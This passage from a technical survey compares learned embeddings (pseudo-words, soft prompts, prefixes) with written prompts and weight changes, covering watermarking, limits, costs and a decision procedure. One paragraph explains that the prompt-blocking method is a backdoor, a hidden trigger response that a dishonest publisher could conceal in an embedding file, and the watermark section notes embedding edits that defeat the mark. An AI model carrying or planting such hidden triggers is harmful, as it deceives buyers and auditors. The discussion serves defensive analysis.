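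Across ten pseudo-words, the second network recovered the whole message from 97.4% of pictures made with simple prompts and 83.7% of those made with varied ones. After the pictures were compressed, cropped or had noise added, the message was still readable in between 78% and 97% of them. The pictures' similarity to those of the original pseudo-word fell from 81.5 to 79.7 on a scale of 100, and their fit to the prompt fell from 25.5 to 24.8. Ordinary watermarks on the training photographs did not survive textual inversion.

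The scheme is weaker against someone who edits the embedding itself. Two simple edits cut the success rate, one to 27% and the other to 34%. Feng and colleagues argue that such edits also harm the pictures, but likeness fell by less than two points on average.

Eight bits also allow only 256 messages, far too few for a popular file. With 255 of them assigned to users, almost any random reading would match a user. Feng and colleagues therefore reserved one message for unmarked pictures and retrained the second network to return that message when a picture has no mark. Even so, 2.8% of unmarked pictures matched a user, so a single picture is poor grounds for an accusation.

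Later work extends the idea. *Watermarking Visual Concepts for Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a disturbance to the generated pictures that worsens the scores of models fine-tuned on them by 21.7%. *TokenTrace* (2026) can identify several marked concepts in one image. It alters the starting noise as well as the prompt's embedding, but someone running an open model could presumably choose different noise. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) uses new learned tokens to control watermarking and access, but also fine-tunes the image network.

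### Pseudo-words that refuse certain prompts

Wu and colleagues try to prevent misuse by training the pseudo-word not to work with words the publisher lists, such as "on fire" for the Eiffel Tower. About half the training steps are ordinary textual inversion. In the others, a listed word appears beside the pseudo-word and the training picture shows something irrelevant, such as a red teapot. The program also drops or swaps words in some training sentences so that the block does not depend on one phrasing.

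The test covered four pseudo-words, each with one blocked phrase, and the pictures were inspected by hand. The unwanted content was absent from 99% to 100% of pictures, compared with 2% to 23% for ordinary pseudo-words. With normal prompts, likeness to the subject was 0.03 to 0.04 lower than for ordinary pseudo-words, which scored 0.64 to 0.80. Blocking three phrases at once also worked 99% of the time, but the substitute pictures began to merge, with an alarm clock taking the shape of the teapot. A word embedding can hold only so much information, so the list of blocked phrases has to stay short.

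A short list leaves out many synonyms. Wu and colleagues also assume that a misuser can't train a pseudo-word from scratch. That assumption is plausible for a private person with few photographs online, but not for the Eiffel Tower, because textual inversion needs only three to five pictures.

The method uses a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger, for protection. A dishonest publisher could use the same training to hide a harmful response in a file that otherwise works normally. A buyer would have as much trouble finding it as an auditor has finding a concealed purpose in a soft prompt.

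## Choosing between a learned embedding, a written prompt and a change of weights

The alternatives to a learned embedding are rewriting the prompt in ordinary words, which needs no training, and changing the model's weights, which can add abilities the model lacks. The table describes the four main kinds of learned embedding, then compares them with these alternatives.

| | Textual inversion | Soft prompt | Prefix-tuning | Reward-trained prefix and suffix |
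|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Three to five pictures | Labelled examples, or a checkable reward | Labelled examples | The score from a reward model |
| Where the vectors enter | In place of a word, before the text encoder | Before the input's word embeddings | As keys and values at every layer | Before and after the encoded prompt |
| Numbers trained | 768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 409,600 for 100 vectors in the largest T5 | 0.1% to 2% of the model's weights | 466,804, which produce 20 vectors |
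| What the user reuses | A word for any prompt | One file for every input of a task | One file for every input of a task | Often nothing beyond one prompt |
| Usual constraint | Normal length, or closeness to a class word | Often only the starting values | A temporary network during training | Orthonormal basis, bounded coefficients, matched averages |
| Typical failure | The picture ignores the rest of the prompt | Results vary between training runs | Influence fades as the input grows | The score rises and the subject disappears |

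A user can put a pseudo-word anywhere in a sentence, so it needs constraints more than other kinds of learned embedding do. A soft prompt stays in one place and serves a whole task. A reward-trained prefix may serve only one prompt, in which case the user must repeat the whole training for the next one.

### What an input can and cannot teach

A prefix can select and combine abilities that the frozen weights already provide, but it struggles to add a new one. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) demonstrated this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They trained a tiny one-layer language model to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it learned to attend to the smallest digits first. They then tried to make it sort in descending order by learning a one-position prefix.

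Let A_ij be the share of attention that position i gives to digit j, and a_i the share that the prefix wins. With the prefix, the share becomes

A′_ij = (1 − a_i) · A_ij

Suppose the input is 2, 6, 0, and the model is about to write its first answer digit, which should be 6. It gives 0.80 of its attention to the 0, 0.15 to the 2 and 0.05 to the 6. If the prefix takes half the attention, these shares fall to 0.40, 0.075 and 0.025, so the 0 still gets 16 times as much as the 6. The prefix also adds its own vector to the result, but this vector points the same way for every list, so its direction doesn't depend on which digit is largest.

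Retraining all the weights gave 85% accuracy on sorting in descending order, and the prefix gave 0%. The same researchers trained another small model on four tasks with no indication of which one to perform, so it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A one-position prefix raised this to between 90% and 98% on whichever task they chose. A longer prefix combined two of the tasks, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. A prefix could not make a model count how often each digit occurs (1% accuracy). A LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters.

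The attention formula is exact only within one layer. A prefix at one layer changes the vectors that the next layer receives, and Wang and colleagues measured considerable changes in attention in deep models. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly toy problems. A large language model has learned so many abilities that few practical tasks are as unfamiliar to it as descending order was to the tiny sorting model.

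Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a similar limit by treating a prompt as evidence. They trained a small model to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Six learned vectors then made it predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time as well as possible. They tested every written prefix of six tokens, and none did this. They then tried to make the model predict a mixture, in which each sequence comes from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin.

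After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the 20% coin, so the best forecast for another head is 76%. After four heads and six tails, it is 24%. A model that considers every bias equally likely forecasts 58% and 42%. Adding the same flips to the prompt in both cases can shift the model's forecasts, but it cannot widen the gap between them from 17 points to 53. It brings them closer together, because each flip then counts for less.

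Learned vectors do not necessarily behave like flips, so the calculation does not strictly cover them. In the experiment, they improved the forecasts but did not reach the best possible ones, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Retraining all the weights produced the best possible forecasts, as did LoRA.

The rule that the weights must already contain the computation needs a qualification. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove that a soft prompt can make a one-layer network with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class. In their construction, each prompt vector stores one sample point and the function's value there. Even an untrained attention layer can average by similarity, so it approximates the function by averaging the stored values, giving more weight to points near the query.

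The prompt in this construction works as a lookup table, so building it requires samples of the answers. For a fairly smooth function of ten variables, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of vectors, so halving the error takes 64 times as many vectors. The vectors also have to get longer as their number grows. An ordinary soft prompt of 20 vectors can't hold such a table for any interesting task.

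### How much text one vector can carry

Researchers measure how much text a single vector can hold by optimising it until a frozen language model reproduces a chosen passage from it, a method called cramming. Earlier work reported cramming 1,568 tokens into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, with almost every token correct.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that scores on the usual test, which supplies the correct preceding text at every position, can be badly misleading. In free generation the model continues from its own output, so one early mistake makes the rest go wrong. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1% on the usual test and 0.4% in free generation, because nearly all the errors fell on the first two tokens.

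They therefore extended the passage one token at a time. They optimised the vector until the model reproduced the text perfectly, added the next token, and continued from the same vector until their optimisation budget ran out. On average, the model could reproduce 1,438 tokens exactly from one vector. The vector supplied about three bits of information per token, and the model's ability to predict text supplied the rest. A vector could presumably hold far fewer tokens of random text.

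Building the vector from 256 coefficients and a learned basis, much as IPGO does, raised the average to 1,697 tokens. For a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the average rose from 335 to 957. But when one basis was trained on 50 passages and then frozen, a vector held only about nine tokens of a new passage. The basis had adapted to its training passages and had not captured a region of vectors that work well in general.

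A crammed vector is close to useless for anything except recitation. Tarasov and colleagues placed one before the text it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the right continuation from four options. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a test that required written answers, it fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

The vector received between 20% and 60% of the attention in some layers. Its share was largest in the late layers, but blocking attention to it there made almost no difference. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy. A large share of attention is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself, which also applies to the attention measurements on pseudo-words.

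### Learned words for separate skills

If one vector can carry so much, a user might hope to learn a word for each skill and combine the words freely. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) first tried this on a small Qwen model that they had taught to apply operations to strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding one to each. They then froze the model and learned 20 vectors for each of two new operations, placing them in the prompt where the operation's name would go. One operation shifts the digits to the right, and the other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

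Every training example used the new operation, usually together with familiar ones. The researchers always left one familiar operation out of these examples so that they could test the new word with it. LoRA, an ordinary soft prompt and the learned words all scored almost perfectly on the kinds of combination seen in training. On combinations with the omitted operation, LoRA did worst and only the learned words did consistently well, averaging 85% for the odd-and-even operation and 72% for the shift.

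When the training examples contained the odd-and-even operation only on its own, accuracy in combination with the omitted operation fell from 85% to 36%. Accuracy also dropped when a word had many more than 20 vectors, probably because the extra vectors let it overfit the training combinations.

The two words also worked together without being trained together, and did better than written prompts with up to 200 worked examples. The result held in a small natural-language test in which Llama-3.2-3B had to write short texts using two forms of argument. Both digit operations closely resemble ones the model already knew, so the results fit the view that learned vectors recombine existing abilities.

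Berthon and colleagues argue that separately trained soft prompts can't be combined in this way, but *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* has since shown that they can, by placing four prompts one after another. During training, half the examples had unrelated text in front of the soft prompt, so that it learned to work alongside other text. Without that step, the average score of the combined prompts was 64.5 instead of 67.8. Exposing the vectors to varied surroundings during training seems to matter more than putting them in a word's place. The prompts still interfered with each other a little. Adding the one for code lowered the score for following instructions from 66.7 to 64.6.

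### Time, memory and storage

The figures below come from different models and machines, so they give orders of magnitude. The file sizes for the soft prompt and LoRA assume four bytes per number and a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 coordinates per vector.

| Option | Training | File | Extra cost at each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewritten by a language model | None | Under a kilobyte | A few more tokens to read |
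| Pseudo-word | About 7 minutes on one GPU (Stable Diffusion XL) | 3 KB (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | None |
| Reward-trained prefix and suffix | 50 images with backward passes, for each prompt | 61 KB | 20 more vectors to read |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | Many backward passes through the model | 0.3 MB | 20 more positions |
| LoRA | Many backward passes through the model | 12 MB | None once merged into the weights |
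| Fully retrained copy (largest T5) | Many backward passes, updating every weight | 42 GB | A separate model in memory |

Soft prompts and LoRA need similar amounts of memory to train because both have to hold the frozen model and its intermediate results, which take far more space than the extra values needed to train either one. For each trained number, the Adam optimiser needs a gradient and two running averages, which take 12 bytes at 32-bit precision. That is about 1 MB for the soft prompt, 36 MB for LoRA and 96 GB for all 8 billion weights.

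The gap widens when one server handles many customised versions. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* timed a 20-billion-weight model on one B200 processor with 32 simultaneous requests, each with its own soft prompt or its own LoRA. The server produced 721 tokens a second with the plain model, 715 with soft prompts and 299 with LoRA. With soft prompts, 95% of requests received their first token within 17 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for LoRA. LoRA avoids this slowdown when everyone uses the same version, because the operator can add its matrices to the weights in advance. The study left measuring the resources needed for training to later work.

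For images, the choice depends on how many prompts the user has. Running IPGO separately on each of the 900 benchmark prompts of Ye and colleagues requires generating 45,000 images per reward. With that many prompts, it may be better to train shared vectors or change the weights once.

### What a written prompt still does better

A written prompt works with closed models, moves easily to the next model and can be read by anyone, but its wording is hard to optimise. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether a good enough written prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A language model that proposes rewrites may still find a good prompt quickly, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

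The proofs also give some guidance on length. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to that of the answers it should produce. A much shorter prompt usually changes too little, while a far longer one tends to outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions. Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt tuned on examples reliably carries over to new cases only if, roughly speaking, the examples outnumber its tokens. A 200-token prompt optimised on 30 examples is therefore likely to do poorly on new cases.

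### A decision procedure

1. Write an ordinary prompt, ask a language model for several rewrites, and compare them on examples kept aside for testing. If one is good enough, or if the model's weights are out of reach, go no further.
2. Find out whether the frozen model can ever do the task. Run 50 varied attempts. Some successes suggest that the weights contain what the task needs. No success still leaves a true rate of up to about 6% plausible, so try a short soft-prompt run before giving up on learned vectors.
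3. If the model can do the task, pick the method that fits the material: a pseudo-word for a few pictures, a soft prompt for labelled examples, and reward-trained vectors for a trustworthy scoring model.
4. Train a small LoRA on the same data. Compare the two on held-out cases and on unrelated tasks, and keep the learned vectors if they are nearly as good or if many versions must share one model.

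A designer who needs one attractive poster of a lighthouse can use written prompts, because the frozen model already draws lighthouses. Training a prefix on a reward would require 50 images plus backward passes. Generating 50 images from a few rewritten prompts takes less computation, and choosing among them by eye avoids a scoring model's blind spots. Learned vectors would make sense only if the designer wanted the same look across a long series.

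A support company sorts messages for 30 clients, each with its own categories and about 2,000 labelled messages. Written instructions come close but keep missing the clients' unwritten habits. The model can clearly do the task, so a soft prompt for each client is a sensible choice. Requests from all the clients can share one batch at nearly full speed, and removing a client means deleting one small file. Saving storage is a weaker reason, since even 30 LoRA files would take only 360 MB. The company should train each prompt from several random seeds.

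Suppose a museum wants a language model to translate letters from a language that barely appears in its training data. Fifty attempts produce no usable sentence, and a soft prompt of 20 vectors, trained on 5,000 translated lines, produces fluent nonsense. The model's weights don't contain the language's vocabulary and grammar, and 20 vectors are poorly suited to storing them. The museum should change the weights, starting with LoRA, and then check that the model still handles the languages it knew before.
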